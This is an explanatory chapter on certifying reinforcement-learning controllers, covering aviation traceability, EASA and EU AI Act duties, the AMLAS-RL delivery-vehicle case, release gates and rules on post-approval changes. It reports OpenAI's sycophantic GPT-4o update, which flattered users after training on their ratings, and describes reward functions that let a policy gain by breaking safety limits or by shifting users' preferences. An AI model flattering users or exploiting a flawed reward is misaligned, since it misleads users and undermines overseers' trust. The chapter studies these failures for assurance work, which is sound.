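If engineers had written the warehouse vehicle's controller by hand, one line of code might slow the vehicle if the side aisle is occupied, or if the crossing is less than 3 metres away and the speed is above 1 metre per second. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, the engineers would have to link this line to the requirements it implements and to the tests for those requirements. An auditor can follow the links in either direction to find requirements that were never implemented, and code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

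For the most critical software, the tests also have to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Four tests are enough for this line:

| Side aisle | Distance | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied | 5 m | 2 m/s | Slow down |
| Clear | 5 m | 2 m/s | Drive on |
| Clear | 2 m | 2 m/s | Slow down |
| Clear | 2 m | 0.5 m/s | Drive on |

Each test differs from the one above it in a single reading, and the action changes every time.

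This method fails for a neural policy. The code that runs the network multiplies readings by parameters, adds the products and applies a function such as ReLU. Developers can trace that code to a requirement that the computer evaluate the network correctly, and a few inputs can exercise every line. But the same code would run a policy that stops for people and one that drives into them. The two policies differ in the values of their 4,546 parameters, and no engineer can link any one parameter to the requirement about occupied aisles. Tracing still works for the parts that people wrote, such as the scanner's software and the shield.

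### What aviation regulators propose

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence about how developers produced a model, an approach it calls learning assurance. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. EASA (2021) describes a W-shaped process for machine learning, in which developers first manage the data, train the model and verify the training. They then turn the model into the version that will run in the aircraft, verify that version, check the data and training independently, and return to the original requirements.

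A policy that generates its own data fits this process only if "data" includes the environment it trained in. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning. The paper also adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous guide to the paper's opening chapters, explains that developers have to show that their training data, scenarios or knowledge are correct, complete and representative. They also need evidence that the model can handle new situations. For the warehouse vehicle, the scenarios would include the simulated crossings, how often people appear there and how they move.

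According to the guide, EASA treats a system's operational design domain (the declared conditions under which it is meant to work) as a "proxy" for traceability. A developer who cannot link an action to a line of code can at least show that the action occurred under conditions the assessment covered. The vehicle's domain might specify a dry floor, speeds up to 2 metres per second and yellow markings at every busy crossing. If the vehicle hits somebody on a wet floor, the investigator knows the operator used it outside those conditions.

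The proxy is much weaker than the link it replaces. A line of code shows what a controller does at an occupied crossing, whereas the domain shows only that the policy is supposed to handle one. The ring positions in which KataGo lost were all legal, so a domain of "legal Go positions" would have included them. Declaring a domain is still useful because testers then know what to cover and operators know what to avoid.

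Developers also have to work out for themselves how to meet EASA's objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls the operational design domain a key part of the developer's argument, but finds no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods to use. It also finds little guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for learning. For example, a developer might have to turn "a busy warehouse" into "somebody steps out at one crossing in ten" and defend that number.

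According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's paper also distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Users need the right amount of information when they act, while engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detailed technical evidence. A message that the vehicle has stopped because the side aisle is occupied could help an operator, but an investigator would still need to test whether the scanner reading caused the stop.

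None of this is binding yet for reinforcement learning. EASA's first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later. They apply to systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so they would also exclude a learned controller that acts alone. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the concept paper closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA still lists it as a proposed issue.

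EASA's rulemaking also has to follow the European Union's AI Act. The first objective of the rulemaking task, set out in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is to respond to the part of the Act that contains the requirements for high-risk systems.

### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and critical infrastructure. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU law. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that working near people does not by itself make a robot high-risk. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating autonomous robots in workplaces as high-risk in general.

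The warehouse vehicle is a machine, so its developer would first have to establish which of the EU AI Act's duties apply directly. In *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, the law firm Sidley asks whether an exemption for machinery extends to surgical robots. The separate Machinery Regulation refers to systems with "self-evolving" behaviour, and many experts want to know what counts as one, according to Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German health-industry portal. A frozen policy changed during training but does not change in use, so its developer could reasonably argue that it is self-evolving or that it isn't.

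Annex IV of the Act lists the technical documentation that the provider of a high-risk system must prepare. It includes the system's general logic, the main design choices and "what the system is designed to optimise for", which for a reinforcement learning policy should mean the reward function. The documentation also covers training methods and data, human oversight, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

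Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs are meant to help identify risks and monitor the system in use. But the Act sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification. A vehicle's log might comply with the wording of Article 12 and still leave out the sensor readings and policy checkpoint that an investigator needs to rerun a decision.

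Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy achieved. Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set before testing.

The Act does not specify those thresholds. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) observes that legal instruments such as Article 15 set expectations but do not give auditors a working specification for a robustness audit. Harmonised standards should fill this gap, and a developer who follows one is legally presumed to conform. In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) write that organisations face legal uncertainty without these standards. Gesundheitsindustrie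 BW adds that, because standards are lacking, more AI systems must be assessed by an outside body.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, gives developers and standards bodies more time. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### One requirement checked against the duties

Suppose the warehouse requires the vehicle to slow down whenever the scanner reports that the side aisle is occupied. For each duty, the table shows what the developer could supply and what would remain unknown about this requirement.

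| Duty | What the developer can supply | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| State what the system optimises for | Reward code, with reasons for the values +1, −10 and +0.2 | Whether the policy learned to respond to the scanner |
| Describe training data and methods | Simulator version, settings, seeds and rollouts | Whether real workers move as the simulated ones do |
| Provide signed test reports | 3,000 clean episodes, 30 of them at occupied crossings | Whether the failure rate at occupied crossings is below 9.5 per cent |
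| Record events | Checkpoint, readings and action for every second | Why the policy acted, and whether the scanner missed somebody |
| Allow human oversight | A display and a stop button | Whether an operator can react in time |
| Declare accuracy | Near-miss rate and the mix of crossings tested | The rate in a warehouse with a different mix |
| Demonstrate robustness | Results with sensor noise and late readings | The effect of disturbances that nobody tested |

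An auditor can use the reward documentation to raise a problem before anybody trains a network. With those three values, driving on gives the highest expected reward while the near-miss risk is below 7.3 per cent, so the policy that maximises reward would break the requirement at some occupied crossings.

A stop button can satisfy the wording of an oversight requirement and still fail to prevent a collision at a crossing. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres during the 1.5 seconds an operator takes to react, then needs another metre to stop. The operator can therefore prevent a collision only if the vehicle is at least 4 metres away when the danger appears.

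Developers can also record reasons along with actions. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, a robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. It records a collision risk of 0.70 and that it would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. It can record these reasons because its program calculates a collision risk and uses it to select the action. A neural policy need not calculate any such quantity, so the developer would have to produce the reasons with a separate explanation method, and the auditor would have to test whether those reasons are true.

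A formal proof covering every permitted scanner reading, speed and distance would show that the frozen network meets the requirement. Current verifiers can easily handle networks as small as the vehicle's, but none of these duties specifically requires a proof.

### An assurance case for a delivery vehicle

An assurance case connects separate documents in an argument that the vehicle is safe enough, which the documents alone do not show. It starts with a claim, such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe in this warehouse", divides it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers through such an argument for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

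Their example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage its load. It has 250 units of energy and uses one per step. AMLAS-RL has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument:

1. **Scope.** The team studies the hazards and sets three requirements. The vehicle must reach its destination with energy left in at least 60 per cent of missions. It must not spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and it may collide with the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions.
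2. **Policy requirements.** The team translates these into requirements for the policy. They stay the same here because the policy controls the whole vehicle. The team marks the limits on unsafe zones and collisions as possible conflicts with reaching the destination.
3. **Data.** The team writes a training plan and an internal test plan instead of collecting a dataset. A separate verification team writes its own plan, which the developers cannot see.
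4. **Learning.** The developers design the reward, train the policy and run 1,000 test missions with everything in random positions.
5. **Verification.** The verification team runs 500 random missions and another 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also builds a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's missions.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the policy as part of the whole delivery system and log the sequences of states that lead to errors.

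In stage 3, the team assesses the simulator where it would usually assess a dataset. It checks whether the simulator reproduces the real dynamics, covers the operating environment, supplies the same kind of sensor readings and leads the policy to explore widely enough.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starts near obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
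| Missions that reach the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues judged that the policy met the requirements in the developers' tests and in a thousand random verification missions. But in missions from the separate verification plan that started near the obstacle, it reached the goal too rarely and spent too long in unsafe zones. They therefore advised returning to stage 3, so the policy never reached stage 6.

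The successful results are also less certain than they look. A policy with a true success rate of 59 per cent would score 60.2 per cent or better in nearly a quarter of such 1,000-mission tests. If the true rate is 60.4 per cent, the team would need about 40,000 missions to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 60 per cent. The shortfall near the obstacle is uncertain too, since a policy with a true rate of exactly 60 per cent would score that low about one time in four.

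The team's figures for unsafe zones don't match the requirement, because they are averages and the requirement limits each mission to 20 steps. If the vehicle spent 5 steps in unsafe zones on four missions out of five and 60 steps on the fifth, the average would be 16, but one mission in five would break the limit. The team should have counted the missions that exceeded the limit.

The mathematical model provides little independent support. It describes the vehicle's state using only its mission status, remaining energy and distances to the obstacle and unsafe zones. The team used 5,000 simulated missions to estimate the probability of moving from one state to another, then calculated the overall rates with a program called PRISM. The calculation is exact for the model, but the model contains sampling errors and leaves out details such as the vehicle's direction. The model is still useful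 for exploring which sequences of states lead to trouble.

### What the reward left out

The developers rewarded the vehicle for getting closer to its goal and penalised it for collisions and for time in unsafe zones. With D for the distance to the goal, β for a scaling factor and n for the number of steps or collisions, the undiscounted rewards over a mission add up to:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t=\beta\,(D_0-D_T)-0.1\,n_{\text{zone}}-10\,n_{\text{collision}}$$

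The energy limit does not appear in this sum, so a slow mission earns as much as a fast one before discounting. The 20-step limit is also missing, so the twenty-first step in an unsafe zone carries the same 0.1 penalty as the first. An auditor who read only the reward would miss two of the three safety requirements. Imrie and colleagues recognise this general problem and tell verifiers to use task-specific measures as well as the reward.

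An auditor also needs the code and raw results. The paper's text describes the costs as penalties, but the printed reward formula subtracts negative costs, which would reward the vehicle for colliding. This is probably a notation error. The collision rate of 7.56 per cent would also mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 missions, which is not a whole number, so an auditor should ask how the developers calculated it.

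Safe reinforcement learning, or Safe-RL, is a family of methods that build safety limits into training or block unsafe actions. These methods help a policy meet the requirements, while AMLAS-RL organises the evidence that it does. For example, the developers could use a constrained Markov decision process and let training adjust the collision penalty until the collision rate falls below 10 per cent. They should also give a cost of 1 to every mission that spends more than 20 steps in unsafe zones and limit how often this happens, because limiting the average time would repeat the mistake in the tests. The policy would still exceed 20 steps on some missions unless the developers set the limit on such missions to zero and training achieved it.

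Imrie and colleagues also suggest adding a shield if the policy causes errors during deployment tests. Another reason they give for testing the whole delivery system is that a vehicle could learn to drive everywhere in reverse, meet all three requirements and still endanger its load.

### A robot that cleans hospital ventilation

All the evidence for the delivery vehicle came from one simulator, which Imrie and colleagues assumed could represent the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. Developers of a physical robot cannot assume this. Lucaj and colleagues examined a more realistic case, deploying robots to clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals.

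They turned the AI Act's duties on risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release into audit criteria for each stage of the robot's life. Their framework also had to account for the Machinery Regulation and rules specific to the robot's use. It addressed three difficulties: the gap between simulation and reality, a policy that nobody can read, and responsibility divided among several parties. If a cleaning robot damages a duct, for example, the developer, the installer and the hospital may each hold only part of the evidence.

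Lucaj and colleagues found that auditing helped with compliance and improved the system when it began early in development. But existing audit methods, which were mainly designed for software and supervised learning, were insufficient for such robots. A developer can fully document simulated tests and still have no guarantee that the physical robot is safe. This is a single case, though OpenAI's robot hand also did much worse outside the simulator.

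Simulated results can be wrong even about what happened in the simulation. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audited the programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task and found errors in them. Re-scoring recorded runs with repaired programs showed that the errors had affected published success rates. If a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of runs and the checking program also passes half of the failures, the reported rate is 95 per cent. The simulated physics can also be wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines errors in how simulators handle contact between objects. Its system stores the seed and the commands sent at every physics step, so that others can replay each episode exactly.

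A signed report of the hospital robot's simulated tests should therefore come with a check of the program that scored them and a comparison with real ducts.

### Process evidence or a ban on opaque policies

One argument for process evidence is that certifiers have never been able to test critical software thoroughly enough to prove it safe. Aviation regulators want less than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this directly would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Certifiers have instead relied on disciplined development, and EASA's approach extends this to learning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that the agency accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims to keep the uncertainty within managed bounds.

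Others are trying to make process evidence measurable. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes CABCA, a specification that translates legal requirements into measurable criteria for auditors to monitor throughout a system's life. This could promptly show that a developer has stopped meeting a criterion, but not whether the criterion was the right one. For example, a monitoring program that tracked average time in unsafe zones would have passed the delivery vehicle in random tests.

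An auditor can find a fault in ordinary software by reading the code, but a fault introduced in training may exist only in the parameters, even when every document is in order. The case for barring opaque policies from critical uses starts from this difference. Readable alternatives are sometimes good enough, as with the decision tree for the power grid and the ACAS X table.

A complete ban would have drawbacks, however, because readable controllers sometimes perform much worse than neural ones. If a neural policy would prevent more accidents than the controller it replaces, a ban would lead to more deaths. Readability also doesn't guarantee safety, as the faulty Pong tree showed.

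EASA's proposal falls between these positions by requiring more evidence where a failure could do more harm. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than normal, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions. A developer who meets such a scheme's requirements may still be liable for harm. Sidley notes that the EU's revised product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, treat software as a product and allow claims even if the software complied with the AI Act.

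The argument for a ban is strongest where the policy is the only protection against serious harm and nobody can prove its critical properties. In the warehouse, the developer could keep the neural policy and put the safety rule in a shield, which certifiers can trace from requirement to code to test. Approval would depend mainly on the shield, the scanner and the brakes. A fault in the policy would delay deliveries instead of injuring people, as long as the shield's rules cover every way the vehicle could hurt somebody.

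## Policies that change after approval

A certifier approves a policy based on evidence about the version examined. How much of that evidence still holds after approval depends on whether the policy is frozen, retrained in batches, or learning continuously in use.

### What an approval covers the next day

If the warehouse vehicle's policy is frozen, the vehicle keeps using the approved function. An auditor can confirm this by comparing the hashes of the installed and approved parameters. Proofs about the network remain valid, and so do test results for the conditions tested. However, the equipment around the network can change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's analysis of European rules, describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the supplier recalibrates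 the first system, the second may work less well although nobody has changed it. The vehicle would have the same problem if an update to its scanner changed how often it reported "occupied".

With batch retraining, the developer collects logs for some weeks, trains a successor and releases it as a new version. The old test results then describe a policy that is no longer in use. Evidence about the brakes and the shield still applies if the developer has not changed them, but the developer has to test the new network.

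A vehicle that updates its policy after each of 500 daily crossings has changed it 500 times by the next day without anyone testing the result. The certifier can approve only what stays fixed, such as the learning rule, the shield and the conditions under which learning stops. If 50 vehicles each learn from their own crossings, the warehouse company also has 50 different policies by the evening. The US medical device regulator, the FDA, addresses this divergence in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It distinguishes global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, and asks manufacturers which local conditions justify a local change.

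### When a policy shapes its own training data

Both kinds of retraining use data that the policy helped to produce. Suppose the vehicle usually doesn't stop at crossings, and workers learn to stay out of its way. The logs then contain few people at crossings, so a successor trained on them learns not to stop, which endangers a new employee who hasn't learned to keep clear. A policy can also change the equipment it controls. Hard braking wears the brakes, so a few months later the same command takes longer to stop the vehicle.

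In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change its later inputs. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, where software sends more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, and the patrols then record more arrests there.

A recommender can change the preferences it measures. Suppose a film service offers a user thrillers and documentaries. The user's preference for thrillers, p, is 0.55, which means that they click on 55 per cent of the thrillers offered and 45 per cent of the documentaries. The policy offers the preferred type 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that people come to like what they see often, so that each week the preference moves a tenth of the way towards the share of thrillers on offer:

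$$p_{t+1}=p_t+0.1\,(0.9-p_t)$$

| Week | Preference for thrillers | Share of offers clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 54% |
| 1 | 59% | 57% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 52 | 90% | 82% |

The click rate rises from 54 to 82 per cent although the policy never changes. To its developers, the recommender would seem to have become better at guessing what the user likes. A user who started with a 45 per cent preference for thrillers would see mostly documentaries and end the year at 10 per cent. The gap between the two users' preferences grows from 10 percentage points to almost 80 over the year.

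A successor trained on the logs from week 10 would correctly learn that the first user strongly prefers thrillers. The developer cannot tell from the logs where that preference came from, but could find out by giving some users an even mix of films. Under the same assumptions, a user in that group would have a preference of 52 per cent after ten weeks instead of 78, so the recommender caused the 26-point difference. Rewarding a learner for clicks over many weeks also rewards it for causing such shifts, because users with strong preferences click more often.

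Evidence from real users suggests a weaker effect. In *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), Nguyen, Hui and colleagues followed users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that learns from its users' ratings. They measured how varied the recommendations were using the tags that people attach to films. The recommendations became slightly less varied over time, but the narrowing was smaller for users who watched the recommended films. These users also gave films higher ratings. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that every loop runs away. The loop in the example does so because of the assumed shift of a tenth per week.

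*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. Feedback loops also complicate audits, because test data collected before a release may not represent the situations the new version will create.

### A statistical gate for new versions

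A developer who releases new versions needs a rule for deciding when one is good enough. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed such a rule in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The developer releases a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its return exceeds the old policy's return, and otherwise keeps the old one. With a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality, the condition is:

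$$\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\;>\;J(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

Here Ĵ is the new policy's average return in n independent tests, b is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong.

Suppose each crossing is one test, with the earlier rewards of +1 for an uneventful drive, +0.2 for slowing down and −10 for a near miss, so b is 11. The old policy has averaged 0.60 per crossing over a long period, and the new one averages 0.65 in tests. With δ at 0.05, the number of tests needed is:

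$$n=\frac{11^2\times\ln 20}{2\times 0.05^2}\approx 72{,}500$$

One vehicle making 500 crossings a day would need 145 days. Even then, a policy whose true average is 0.65 would pass only about half the time, because its test average is about as likely to fall below 0.65 as above it.

The number is so large because the bound allows for the worst possible spread of returns. A normal approximation uses the measured spread instead and, with a standard deviation of 0.8, needs only about 700 crossings. But if near misses happen at 0.4 per cent of crossings, 6 per cent of samples of that size contain none, and in those samples the policy appears to average about 0.69. The approximation is least reliable for rare events that sharply reduce the return, which matter most here. Off-policy evaluation avoids new test runs by estimating the return from the old policy's logs, but its weights can make the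 range b much larger.

A policy with a higher return may also be more dangerous. Suppose the old policy slows down at 47 per cent of crossings and has near misses at 0.2 per cent, while the new one slows down at 38 per cent and has near misses at 0.4 per cent. These rates give the average returns of 0.60 and 0.65, so a version with twice as many near misses could pass the gate. The developer needs a separate upper bound on the near-miss rate and a bound for each of the other requirements.

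The guarantee also weakens with each candidate tried. If a developer tests 20 candidates that are no better than the old policy, one may well pass by luck. Dividing δ by 20 restores the guarantee for the whole group but, in this example, doubles the number of tests needed per candidate to about 145,000. Thomas and colleagues instead use part of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it.

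That works only once, because if the developer uses the same test data for the next release, the earlier results have already influenced the choice of candidates. FDA therefore asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this bias. Using fresh data for each release avoids it, but the chances of error still add up across releases. A developer could allow a δ of 0.025 for the first release and halve it each time, which keeps the total below 0.05. By the tenth release, confirming the same improvement would take about 240,000 crossings.

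It also matters which earlier version a new one is compared with. Some gates allow a new version to be slightly worse on one measure, up to a set margin. If each version may be one percentage point worse than its predecessor, ten releases can lose ten points without failing a test. In one of FDA's examples, the manufacturer of a patient monitor may accept a small loss in sensitivity to reduce false alarms, but has to measure that loss against the original device.

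### Regression tests between versions

A gate based on averages can miss a change in a small group of states. Before every release, regression tests look for such changes by repeating the earlier comparison of two checkpoints on a fixed set of states. Through policy churn, retraining can also change actions in states it was not meant to affect, so the developer should include such states in the set.

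For the warehouse vehicle, one set could contain 1,000 states in which the side aisle is occupied and the old policy slows down. If the new policy drives on in any of them, the developer blocks the release. If it slows down in all 1,000, the 3/n rule supports a claim that it drives on in at most 0.3 per cent of similar states. A second set could contain every situation that has led to a near miss, and a third could contain a random sample from recent logs. Some changes in behaviour in the third set are intended, so somebody has to review them.

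The 0.3 per cent figure holds only if the developer drew the states at random and did not train on them. The fixed states also come from the old policy's trips, so they may leave out situations that a faster new policy would reach. Liu's two networks agreed more or less often depending on which of them had reached the states. The developer should therefore also compare the versions on states from the new policy's test runs.

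Fixed tests missed a fault in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version of its GPT-4o model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but the trial could not expose the fault by asking users whether they liked the new version, because they enjoyed being flattered. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

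### European rules on later changes

Article 43(4) of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires a new conformity assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system. CERRE explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

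Under a special rule, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, had them checked in the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Union's *Recital 128* (2024) describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". According to CERRE, the changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. A provider can therefore need fewer reassessments later by having a wider range of changes assessed at the start.

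The Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider has to describe these changes. A provider might write "The policy will update from its own logs", which describes a procedure that could lead to almost any behaviour, or "The policy will always slow down when the scanner reports 'occupied'", which sets a limit that an auditor can test. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE wants them to include examples of changes that do and do not qualify, and measurable thresholds where possible.

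European product guidance allows a manufacturer to skip repeat tests on aspects that a modification has not affected. This is reasonable for an unchanged emergency stop on a machine with a new motor. But after retraining a neural network, the developer cannot assume that any part of its behaviour is unaffected, and needs regression tests to find out what has changed.

The Act also covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 15(4), as adopted in 2024, providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and address any such loops with suitable measures. A control group like the one in the film example would help to detect a loop, but the Act sets no limit on how strong a loop may be. The Act also requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle,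 but Nolte and colleagues point out that it does not define "consistent" or "lifecycle".

As a machine, the warehouse vehicle also falls under the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) explains that the Regulation avoids the term "AI" and refers to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Annex III requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in the risk assessment. It prohibits changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space.

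These rules suit a learning policy inside a fixed shield. The vehicle could learn which route to take, but not to reduce the distance at which the shield stops it. Manufacturers must also record each version of safety software they install and keep that record for five years after installation. An outside body must assess machines that use self-evolving systems for safety functions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act whose products mainly follow their own sector's rules. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 15 and its rule on feedback loops. Article 43(4) is not among those parts, so the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial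 modification appears to determine when a changed vehicle needs a new assessment.

### Change plans for medical devices

FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a new device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in 2022. The guidance, which it reissued in August 2025, is not binding. A plan has three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether software or people will carry it out.
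2. **Modification protocol.** This sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results a new version must achieve, along with how the manufacturer will release and monitor it.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. Suppose, hypothetically, that software recommends ventilator settings and the plan allows retraining for one group of patients. The manufacturer retrains the model but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. It then needs a new submission because it has departed from the protocol, even though the plan listed the change.

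An unplanned improvement can also require a new submission. In the patient monitor example, the retrained model can predict that a patient will become unstable, while the old model could only detect instability. The manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

FDA says it will consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, which it also calls continuous learning, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates. Its guidance shows how a manufacturer could apply for authorisation of a device that learns by reinforcement in use, but names no such device that FDA has authorised. The guidance's six example devices are hypothetical, and none of them learns from rewards as it treats patients. In a 2019 discussion paper, FDA wrote that the AI software it had authorised until then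 typically used algorithms locked before sale. The iLet insulin pump, which FDA cleared in 2023, does adapt its doses to the user's glucose readings, but it uses control algorithms designed in advance rather than reinforcement learning.

### Which changes need a new approval

| Rules | Change allowed under the existing approval | Change that needs a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider fixed it in advance, and the first assessment covered it | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose |
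| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer planned it, or it adds no risk that calls for new protection | An unplanned change that adds a hazard or raises a risk and requires new protective measures |
| FDA change plans | The plan lists it, and the manufacturer followed the protocol | A significant change outside the plan, or a planned one made by another method |

All three depend on what the developer planned, but they can give different results for the same change. Suppose the vehicle retrained for the earlier delivery contract, which doubled the reward for an uneventful drive, now accepts more risk. Under the AI Act, this would be a substantial modification if the vehicle no longer met the requirements it was assessed against. Under the Machinery Regulation, the developer could argue that the existing shield controls the extra risk, so no new protective measures are necessary. If the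 FDA's approach applied to warehouses, the developer would need a new submission, because the plan did not include a new reward and the change could significantly affect safety.

The FDA's approach is the most useful of the three for a policy retrained in batches, because the manufacturer must commit to tests and pass marks before seeing the new version. A statistical gate and a set of regression tests would fit into the protocol. The approach is harder to apply to continuous learning, where each update would have to pass the tests before the next one began.

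### Freezing or updating

Freezing a policy ensures that the approval evidence still applies to the policy in use, but that evidence may become out of date if the warehouse changes. Suppose the approved vehicle slows down at every busy crossing and has near misses only at quiet ones. These near misses occur at 0.4 per cent of all crossings. A new night shift then triples the risk at quiet crossings. The overall rate rises to 1.2 per cent, above the limit of 1 per cent, although the policy has not changed.

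The operator would notice this quickly, because 500 crossings a day would produce about six near misses instead of two. An increase in rarer failures would take much longer to notice. If collisions rose from one to two in every 10,000 crossings, the vehicle would average ten in 100 days instead of five. But an unchanged vehicle would also have ten or more in about 3 per cent of 100-day periods. An operator who waited for clear evidence would allow several avoidable collisions.

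Updating the policy lets it adapt to the night shift, but the developer then has to collect new test evidence. A single vehicle would need 145 days per test, so it could not keep up with a warehouse that changes every month. A fleet of 50 vehicles running the same version would collect the 72,500 crossings in three days. Continuous local learning adapts fastest but is the hardest to test, because each vehicle would have its own policy and only its own crossings would be direct evidence about that policy.

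The law can also discourage updates. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk rules generally apply to systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly after the rules take effect. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change. A private company with an older system can therefore avoid the new duties by not updating it, even if an update would make it safer.

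If a policy could injure someone, the best compromise is usually to release tested versions and freeze each one between releases. The developer can monitor the frozen version, retrain when conditions change, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have a plan to roll back an update. Rolling back restores a tested policy, but it doesn't restore the old conditions. For example, workers who have become used to a vehicle that always stops may keep stepping out in front of it after a rollback to a version that sometimes doesn't.
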